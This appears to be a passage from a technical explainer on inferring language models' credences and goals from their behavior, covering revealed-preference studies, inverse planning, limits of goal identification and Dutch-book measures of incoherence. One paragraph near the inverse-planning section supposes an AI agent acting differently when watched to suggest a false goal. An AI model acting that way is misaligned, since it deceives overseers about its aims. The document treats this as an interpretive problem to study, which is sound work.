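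Rewards during training come closer to a real stake because they change the model's weights. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the decisions improved without a matching improvement in stated probabilities. The models may have learned to choose the right action without using the probability they would report. Rewarding both accurate probabilities and good decisions improved both, but the gains depended on asking for probabilities and decisions in the same format as in training.

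## Inferring beliefs and desires together from actions

An interpreter who accepts a model's stated probabilities as its credences can infer its utilities from its decisions. Yamin and colleagues do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the four models and four medical tasks from their tests of stated probabilities. They estimate which utilities would best explain each model's decisions.

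### Estimating costs from diagnoses

A model can diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer. Its loss depends on three costs:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} c_{FP} & \text{if it diagnoses the condition in a healthy patient} \\ c_{FN} & \text{if it rules out the condition in an ill patient} \\ c_{D} & \text{if it defers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model's credence that the patient has the condition is $p$, the expected loss is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing it, $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling it out, and $c_D$ for deferring. Yamin and colleagues put these losses into the logit rule and search for the costs that make the model's decisions most probable. Since that rule doesn't fix the scale of the costs, they can estimate only ratios, such as $c_{FN}/c_{FP}$.

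Suppose a model rules out the condition when $p$ is below 12.5%, diagnoses it when $p$ is above 50%, and defers in between. Let the loss from a false alarm be 1. Diagnosing and deferring must be equally good at 50%, so the loss from deferring is 0.5. Ruling out and deferring must be equally good at 12.5%, so the loss from a missed case is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4. The logit rule makes similar estimates possible when noise makes the switching points inexact.

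The table shows how often the models made the best decision, given their probabilities and a set of penalties for errors. The penalties came either from the model's own description of how it weighs errors or from its decisions.

| Model | Costs the model described | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's stated probability in the decision prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
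| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, often exaggerating how much more weight they gave to missed cases than to false alarms. On the diabetes task, the fitted weights matched 98.6% of the decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while the weights it described matched none.

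However, a good match doesn't always show that a model weighed the costs. Some models deferred for almost every patient, which a deferral cost near zero would explain whatever their credences were. The prompt may have contributed to these deferrals. It asked whether the model could make a decision, and the researchers counted "no" as deferring, but a model might answer "no" just because the record was inconclusive.

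Random errors in the stated probabilities have little effect on the estimates. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. A consistent distortion would have a much larger effect. If a model always reported half its real odds of disease, it would seem to treat missed cases as twice as bad as it really does.

### Whether costs and credences change separately

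Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use, then estimated the models' costs again from the new decisions. The estimates usually moved towards the stated costs, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and did so most often for DeepSeek R1.

If costs and credences are separate parts of a model's decision-making, an interpreter should be able to predict the effect of changing only one. The researchers predicted how much each instruction would reduce the model's losses, assuming that the instruction changed the model's costs but not its credences. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56 when the researchers assumed that the model adopted the stated costs, and 0.91 when they used costs estimated from its new decisions. The 0.91 correlation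 is weaker evidence than it seems, because those costs were estimated from the same decisions whose effects they predict.

The researchers then gave the models the correct probability for each patient. Predictions that assumed this changed only the models' credences, and not their costs, had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions allowed the costs to change too. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had a higher cost.

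Information about costs also affected stated probabilities. When the researchers repeated the original probability question to Llama, its answers typically differed by 0.10, but adding costs to the question moved them by 0.22. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the figures were 0.09 and 0.11. A patient's chance of being ill doesn't depend on how bad it would be to miss the illness, so an interpreter should be cautious about combining Llama's probabilities from one prompt with its decisions from another.

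### Poor planning that looks like a preference

The logit rule treats an agent's mistakes as random. In a game with several rounds, an agent may also make systematic mistakes, for example by ignoring everything after the current round. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates preferences and planning faults together from models' choices in three games about shared resources. It assumes that a model values the outcome of a game, apart from a constant scaling factor, as

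$$U = \theta_m\bigl[(1-\theta_a)X + \theta_a Y\bigr] - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y| + \theta_{env}E,$$

where $X$ is the model's own earnings, $Y$ is its partner's, and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The four weights represent concern for money, for the partner's share of it, for equality and for the environment. Five more numbers describe how the model chooses: how noisy its choices are, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

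Suppose each token the model contributes to a common fund returns 0.4 tokens to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner, who copies the model's previous contribution. Contributing a token costs the model 0.6 now and earns it 0.8 in the next round. A model that cares only about its own money should therefore contribute in every round except the last. If it never contributes, it may be considering only the current round, or it may object to environmental damage that the contributions cause. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the game so that contributions help the environment. A short-sighted model that cares only about money would still not contribute.

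The researchers gave three open-weight models personas with different priorities and used 500 scenarios for each game. Across the preference weights, the priorities inferred from choices had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with those in the instructions, depending on the game. The researchers generally predicted new choices better when they fitted both preferences and planning faults than when they assumed near-perfect planning.

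The exact weights were less reliable. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the average inferred environmental weight was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another, where players took resources from a shared stock. Taking less in that second game could both protect the environment and raise a player's own earnings, so the choices may have been weak evidence of which of the two a model cared about.

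The study also couldn't test what the models believed about their partners. The prompt disclosed the partner's rule, and the analysis assumed that the model accepted it. If a model wrongly expected its partner to stop contributing, it might refuse to contribute and seem selfish. The researchers acknowledge that inaccurate expectations could distort the inferred preferences in less controlled games. They also acknowledge that when preferences and planning faults are fitted together, more than one combination may explain the same choices.

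### Inverse planning and the folder example

Inverse planning means inferring beliefs and goals by asking which of them would have led a planner to the observed actions. The interpreter lists possible pairs of a belief $b$ and a goal $g$, gives each a prior probability, and works out how likely an agent with that pair would be to act as this one did. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(b,g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(b,g)\,P(\text{actions} \mid b,g).$$

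The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the interpreter divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1.

Suppose an AI agent has a choice of two folders and opens folder 1. It expects a certain report to be in one of the folders, and it wants either to read the report or to avoid it. If it wants to read the report, the probability that it opens the folder where it expects to find it is 0.9. If it wants to avoid the report, that probability is 0.1. The interpreter starts by considering all four combinations of belief and desire equally likely.

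| What the agent first expected and what it wants | Before any action | After it opens folder 1 | After it learns that the report is in folder 2 and opens folder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in folder 1, wants it | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Report in folder 1, avoids it | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Report in folder 2, wants it | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Report in folder 2, avoids it | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

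After the agent opens folder 1, two opposite explanations are equally probable, at 0.45 each. The agent may want the report and expect it in folder 1, or it may want to avoid the report and expect it in folder 2. Seeing the agent open folder 1 again in the same circumstances wouldn't make either explanation more probable than the other, because both predict this equally well.

The interpreter then tells the agent that the report is in folder 2, and the agent opens folder 2. If it believed the message, it now expects the report there whatever it expected before, so the probability of opening folder 2 is 0.9 if it wants the report and 0.1 if it doesn't. The explanation that it wants the report and first expected it in folder 1 had a probability of 0.45, and multiplying this by 0.9 gives 0.405. The results for all four explanations add up to 0.5, so the new probability of this explanation is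 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81. The total probability that the agent wants the report is 0.9.

This conclusion depends on the agent believing the message. If it ignored the message and kept its original expectation, the same two actions would leave all four explanations at 0.25. An interpreter who gives an agent information to set its beliefs should therefore check that the agent has accepted it, for instance by using another copy of the same context to ask the agent where the report is.

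### Testing the method against human judgments

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 were stipulated for simplicity, but inverse planning normally calculates them from a model of how the agent plans. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared such calculations with people's judgments about animated agents moving through simple mazes. The agent could stay still or move in one of eight directions at each step. Until it reached its goal, each step lowered its utility by 1 if it stayed still or moved straight, and by $\sqrt{2}$ if it moved diagonally. They assumed that the agent chose its moves by a noisy choice rule like McFadden's.

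Suppose one object is five squares north of the agent and another is five squares east, with no walls in the way. If the agent steps north, the shortest route starting with that step has length 5 to the northern object and 6.41 to the eastern one. If the noise parameter $\beta$ is 1, the agent is about four times ($e^{1.41}$) as likely to take this step if it wants the northern object as if it wants the eastern one. An observer who began with equal probabilities would now be 80% confident that the agent wants the northern object. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the observer would be 94% confident, because a less noisy agent is less likely to step north by mistake.

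In three experiments, people judged an agent's goal while it was moving, judged afterwards what its goal had been earlier, and predicted what it would do next. Baker and colleagues compared these answers with versions of the method that made different assumptions about goals. They give the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or finished one errand and started on the next. An observer who assumes that people have one fixed goal would have to treat the turn as an error, while one who thinks goals can change at every step would learn almost nothing from where she had walked before. The results supported the idea that people infer goals approximately rationally and can consider several kinds of goal.

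These experiments didn't require observers to infer beliefs, because the method assumed that the agent knew the whole maze. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also inferred what the agent could see. What an agent can see limits what it could have learned, so knowing this helps an observer decide whether an odd route reflects an odd desire or missing information. A log of an AI agent's context window can record every document the agent has read, but this doesn't show what the agent concluded from them.

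### Planners that make mistakes

A noisy choice rule poorly describes an agent that makes a bad plan and then follows it carefully. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead assume that the agent searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and then plans again. In one of their games, an agent needs keys to open doors and reach colored gems. It might use its only key on the nearest door and get stuck, even though each step seemed sensible at the time.

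Their algorithm keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, the algorithm extends the plans that have run out, gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action, and can drop those that fit badly. The observer therefore doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with eight people's judgments of ten routes, six of which involved mistakes or failure. Its goal probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for an older method that used a noisy choice rule. In one route, the agent turned back to collect a key it had missed. People and the new algorithm both treated this as strong evidence about which gem the agent wanted. The older method treated turning back as a fairly likely random error and kept favoring the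 wrong gem.

The algorithm also worked on a cybersecurity problem with 20 possible goals, such as stealing data from particular servers. Three quarters of the way through the agent's actions, the algorithm ranked the right goal first 87% of the time, while the practical version of the older method did no better than guessing. When five people controlled the agent in the gem game, the algorithm found their goal 79% of the time at the same stage, although it had no information about how they planned.

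These tests used short lists of goals, and the algorithm didn't infer false beliefs about the environment. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) presents an algorithm that doesn't need a fixed list of goals, in a game where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. If the agent puts "i" on "n", the algorithm proposes "pink" as a possible goal. If the agent then puts "t" on "p", "pink" becomes unlikely and the algorithm drops it. An interpreter of an AI agent needs a similar way to propose new explanations, because Bayes' rule can compare only the explanations the interpreter has thought of. If the agent in the folder example were looking for a password, all four explanations would be wrong, but their probabilities would still add up to 1.

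An interpreter also needs a formal description of the agent's situation. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) converts written descriptions of situations into a form that planning software can use, then applies inverse planning. Interpreters could try this with the written logs of AI agents. The study of shared-resource games is closer to a direct application to language models, but it infers their preferences and planning faults, not their beliefs.

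### Why behavior alone does not determine the goal

Computer scientists often describe an agent's desires with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The agent's policy is what it would do in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, even if the agent plans perfectly. In the simplest case, every action has a reward of zero, so every policy is optimal. Similarly, an agent that always opens a folder containing a report and an invoice might want either document.

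More varied observations can remove much of this ambiguity. An interpreter could put the report and the invoice in different folders and see which folder the agent opens. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer who could watch a perfect planner in every possible environment would be uncertain only about the arbitrary zero and unit of the reward scale.

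Armstrong and Mindermann show that this remedy fails if the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans. They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which is any procedure that turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and errors, so mistaken beliefs also count as part of it. The same policy can then come from very different agents:

- The agent's planner ignores rewards and always produces this policy, so any reward function fits.
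- The agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the only actions it finds rewarding are the ones it takes.
- The agent has exactly the opposite desires to the ones it seems to have, and its planner always pursues the opposite of what it wants.

The folder example shows why the last possibility is hard to exclude. A perverse agent that wants to avoid the report, but always plans as if it wanted the report, would open the same folders as a normal agent that wants it. If the interpreter considers perverse and normal planners equally likely, the probability that the agent wants the report stays at one half after any number of observations. Davidson's interpreter had a similar problem after mistaking the farmer's frowns for smiles.

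Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably identify an agent's desires. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and one in which the agent ignores its rewards needs hardly any more. The explanation with opposite desires and a perverse planner is only slightly longer than the original, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

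A realistic explanation of a person would probably be longer than these strange ones, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim about length informally and call it a conjecture. They prove the part about opposite desires, but the proof assumes a programming language that can briefly express simple operations like reversing a sign. A language designed to favor one explanation could make that explanation the shortest.

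### Assumptions and data that help

An interpreter therefore has to make assumptions about how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or an approximately rational way of pursuing it. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Davidson's principle of charity is a similar assumption for interpreting speech.

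Researchers usually assume noisy rationality, which means that an agent is more likely to choose better options than worse ones. This rules out perverse planners, but it can also lead an interpreter to mistake a repeated error for a desire. If a software fault makes an agent always open the first folder in a list, an interpreter who assumes noisy rationality will become more and more confident that the agent wants whatever it expects to find there. Researchers can add particular faults to the model, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did with limited planning, but this helps only with faults they have thought of.

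Another approach is to give a language model a goal, measure its typical planning mistakes, and allow for those mistakes when interpreting what it does without instructions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* offers some evidence that such measurements carry over between tasks. The researchers used the preferences and planning faults they had fitted in one game to predict a model's choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as predictions that assumed the model perfectly pursued the goals in its instructions. But the model was following the same persona in both games, and it might plan differently when pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

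An agent could also choose its actions to influence how others interpret them. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses this idea to design animations, choosing characters' movements so that viewers recognize when one is helping another. An AI agent that knew someone was watching could do the same to suggest a goal it didn't have. If it opened folder 2 only to look helpful, the interpreter's 0.9 probability that it wanted the report would be too high, because the calculation left out the desire to make a good impression. An interpreter can include that desire among the possible goals, but then needs to observe the agent when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

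## Measuring incoherence and finding the nearest coherent credences

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and, in a separate context window, a probability of 0.5 that it won't. These answers are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. An interpreter can measure how far they are from coherence and find the coherent probabilities closest to them. Whether the model really has those coherent credences depends on how it acts.

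### De Finetti's theorem

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified a person's degree of belief in an event with the price they would consider fair for a bet on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. If a model gave rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.5, and priced tickets accordingly, it would pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 50p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever the weather.

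De Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If the probabilities are coherent, each ticket costs exactly its average payout, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero and can't make money in every case. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that because the theorem holds in both directions, checking for a Dutch book is a complete test. If a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. The test also doesn't require knowing which events happened.

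A model's incoherence matters even if nobody bets against the model. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* treats a Dutch book as a kind of logical inconsistency. On this view, an agent is incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Doubling every stake doubles the profit, so a measure of incoherence needs a limit on the bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total stake to 1. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability of event $i$, and let $b_i$ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$, and 0 otherwise. The largest profit that a bettor can guarantee is

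$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

The bettor chooses the stakes that maximize the worst-case profit. With the two weather tickets, the bettor sells half of each, collects 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, and pays out 0.50, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, which change each answer by 0.1. Any other coherent pair changes one of the answers by more. If "nearest" means that the largest change to any single answer is as small as possible, that change always equals the largest guaranteed profit.

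To see why the profit can't be larger, suppose some coherent probabilities differ from the stated ones by at most $d$. If the coherent probabilities were the true chances, each bet would earn the bettor at most $|b_i|\,d$ on average, so all the bets together would earn at most $d$. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that the best set of bets reaches this limit when $d$ is as small as possible.

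In each outcome, the profit is a linear function of the stakes, so a computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity within linear limits. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar's study, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the next range, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability it gave the combined range. Buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the combination guarantees a profit of about 0.011, a third of the gap.

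Other limits on the stakes correspond to other distances. If the bettor can stake up to 1 on *each* event, the weather tickets guarantee a profit of 0.2. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a proof by De Bona and Finger that the guaranteed profit under this limit equals the smallest total correction that makes the credences coherent. But many coherent pairs can be equally near by this measure. Moving to 0.7 and 0.3, to 0.6 and 0.4, or to 0.5 and 0.5 takes a total correction of 0.2.

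A Dutch book can also use bets placed at different times. In an earlier example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.84, but the probability averaged 0.91 after the model wrote its next answer. A bettor could buy a ticket on "yes" at 0.84, sell it back at the later price, and guarantee a profit of 0.07 by making side bets on the model's next answer. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest share of initial wealth such bets can guarantee extracting is $\delta/(1+\delta)$. For a yes-or-no question, $\delta$ is the difference between the current probability and the average later one, so here the share is 0.07/1.07, or about 6.5%.

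### Early tests of language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. They combined the answers into sums that the laws of probability require to be zero, such as

$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \land B) - P(A \lor B)$$

and

$$P(A) + P(B \land \neg A) - P(A \lor B).$$

The models' errors resembled people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms tend to average near zero, while sums with more plus than minus terms come out too high.

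Zhu and Griffiths explain this pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. On this theory, a person estimates a probability from a few imagined cases and then moves the estimate towards 0.5, which is sensible when there is little evidence. With eight imagined cases and a weak prior, a person whose underlying probability is $\theta$ answers $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$ on average. The extra 0.1 cancels in the first sum but not in the second. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training to predict text has a similar effect. If so, a model could have coherent credences and still give incoherent answers.

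In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts against ten rules. One requires the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$ given $A$ to equal the probability of both. They also measured inconsistency by guaranteed profit, but with a logarithmic pricing rule that treats the same error as more serious near 0 or 1. Forecasts failed a check if they were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of pairs based on news articles.

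More consistent models generally made better forecasts. Across the forecasters, the correlation between overall inconsistency and average squared error was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. The conditional-probability check correlated more strongly with error, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so an easy check can be a poor guide to accuracy.

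### Incoherence in stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar test all the rules at once for a fixed list of events. They gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, for 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. They divided the possible returns into four ranges. Combining these ranges gives 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session.

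The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about a hundred times higher, 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2. So, on average, making Mistral's answers to the 14 questions coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but their rankings by accuracy and by coherence were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

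Most of the further tests used only GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence increased when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Closely connected events produced more incoherence than the same number of loosely connected ones, so the increase wasn't just due to having more questions. Chance variation between runs wasn't the main cause either, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

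Andrews and Sarkar also added seven short remarks from the person requesting the forecast. In one, the person said their phone battery was at 70%, and in another, that they had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the remarks significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%.

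Such a remark can make answers incoherent by moving the probabilities of opposite events in the same direction. Suppose a model would otherwise give a probability of 0.3 to the stock falling and 0.7 to it not falling. If the remark moves both answers a quarter of the way towards 0.7, they become 0.4 and 0.7, and someone betting against the model can make a guaranteed profit of 0.05. Optimism might be evidence about the stock, but then it should raise the probability of one event and lower that of its opposite.

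When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore give coherent probabilities when all the questions are in one prompt, but this doesn't show that it based its separate answers on those same probabilities.

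### Rewording noise and lasting inconsistency

A model may seem incoherent because its answers change with the wording of a question, or because its answers conflict however the questions are worded. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates these possibilities using the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

In one problem, several news sources, some careful and some careless, report on whether a textile plant will close. A model has to judge from a newspaper's past record whether it is careful. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with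 the value implied by its other answers.

He measures the gap in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If a model's other answers implied a probability of 0.307 but it answered 0.40 directly, the gap would be 0.41. Near a probability of one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

For some of the problems, Potash asked every question in three wordings. If the gaps for the three wordings are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, they average to zero and are due to the wording. If they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an inconsistency of about 0.3 lasts across wordings. The table gives the results for seven models, with 95% intervals for the lasting inconsistency.

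| Model | Average gap | Lasting inconsistency | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
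| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings should help GLM more. DeepSeek's lasting inconsistency is larger than its average gap because the measure of lasting inconsistency gives large errors more weight, and DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most problems but far off on a few. The intervals are wide because only 57 problems contributed to the last two columns.

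For most models, the lasting gaps varied in direction from problem to problem, so no fixed correction would remove them. More reasoning didn't help either. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used nearly 17,000.

In every model, a large gap between the direct answer and the value implied by the model's other answers was a sign of error. This is partly inevitable, because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Which of the two was less accurate varied by model. On the problems with the largest gaps, Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 1.68, compared with 1.25 for the implied values. Claude Haiku's direct answers were more accurate than its implied values, with average errors of 0.89 and 1.41 respectively.

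The amount of incoherence also depends on how the interpreter reads the model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B about 480 statements and their negations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 for next-token probabilities and 0.122 for probabilities the model stated. The next-token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and the stated ones to slightly more. An interpreter would therefore get different credences depending on which set they repaired.

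### Choosing the nearest coherent probabilities

To repair incoherent answers, an interpreter can replace them with the nearest coherent probabilities, which mathematicians call projection. The result depends on the measure of distance. If the repaired probability of rain is $x$, its squared distance from the original answers is

$$(x - 0.7)^2 + \bigl((1-x) - 0.5\bigr)^2.$$

This is smallest when $x$ is 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for no rain. Relative entropy, a measure from information theory, is

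$$x \ln\frac{x}{0.7} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{0.5}.$$

Dividing both answers by their total of 1.2 minimizes the relative entropy and gives 0.583 and 0.417. Minimizing the squared measure instead means subtracting the same amount from both answers. The logarithmic rule that Paleka and colleagues use gives 0.604 and 0.396.

These differences are small, but they can matter for unlikely events. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.98 to a bridge staying up and 0.12 to it collapsing. The repaired probability of collapse is 0.07 with squared distance, 0.11 with relative entropy and 0.05 with the logarithmic rule.

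An interpreter may also have several answers to each question. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi combined the estimates of several human judges by looking for the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the estimates. If a model gives rain and no rain probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5 and 0.5 in another, this method gives a probability of rain of 0.55.

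### Why repair improves accuracy

The main argument for repair is that it can make a forecast more accurate whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this for any proper scoring rule, a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their real probabilities. They show that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome, and that no forecast has this advantage over a coherent one. Philosophers call this advantage accuracy dominance, and *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) describes how they use the theorem to argue that credences should be coherent.

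The table gives the total squared penalty for the two weather forecasts. If it rains, for example, the original answers have a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34.

| Rain, no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (original) | 0.340 | 0.740 |
| 0.600, 0.400 (squared distance) | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.583, 0.417 (relative entropy) | 0.347 | 0.681 |

Moving to the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether or not it rains. On a graph with the probability of rain on one axis and that of no rain on the other, the coherent forecasts form a line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). These endpoints are the two possible outcomes, and the squared penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving the forecast to the line at a right angle brings it closer to both endpoints.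 *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses a distance of this kind to measure incoherence, so the weather forecasts would score 0.02.

The repair based on relative entropy slightly increases the squared penalty if it rains. Each proper scoring rule has its own measure of distance, and the guarantee applies only when the repair uses the matching one. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) gives this guaranteed gain as a reason for choosing the nearest coherent credences. But an interpreter who wants to use the argument must first choose a proper scoring rule, and the theorem doesn't determine which one.

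The guarantee also covers only the total penalty for all the events. If it rains, the repaired forecast has a larger penalty for its probability of rain, 0.16 instead of 0.09, and a smaller one for its probability of no rain. This may help explain a result from Paleka and colleagues. They built a forecaster that generated questions related to the one it was asked, repaired GPT-4o mini's answers to all of them, and returned only the repaired answer to the original question. The repair made the forecaster more consistent on the rules it used, but didn't reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on other rules.

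Partial repair can help too. Changing the weather forecasts to 0.65 and 0.45 halves the guaranteed profit and lowers the squared penalty whether it rains or stays dry. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel use such improvements to explain why an agent that can't be perfectly coherent should still try to be approximately coherent. They measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and show that some ways of reducing it both improve accuracy and reduce losses to Dutch books. Other ways can reduce accuracy. A model that changed its answers to 0.9 and 0.1 would be perfectly coherent, but if it stayed dry, the penalty would be 1.62 instead of 0.74.

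Babic objects that luck could then determine which of two incoherent agents is more rational, because updating by Bayes' rule can make an agent more or less coherent depending on what it learns. Suppose a model with the original weather credences also has credence 0.6 that the barometer will fall, 0.7 given rain and 0.3 given no rain. If the barometer falls, its updated credences in rain and no rain would be 0.82 and 0.25, which sum to 1.07. If the barometer doesn't fall, they would be 0.53 and 0.88, which sum to 1.40. A model's incoherence on one set of evidence may therefore be a poor guide to its incoherence on another.

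In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek accepts the measures of accuracy but argues that Staffel chose the wrong measure of practical value. A model that a bettor could exploit might still make good decisions in the situations it actually faces.

### Better advice or the model's own credences?

The accuracy argument shows that an agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 would be more accurate with 0.6 and 0.4, but not that the agent already has those credences. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any true beliefs.

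An interpretationist could go further and treat the repaired probabilities as the model's credences. Davidson's principle of charity favors making an agent's beliefs consistent, and the repaired probabilities are consistent while staying close to the model's original answers. But on that view, they must also help to explain the model's behavior.

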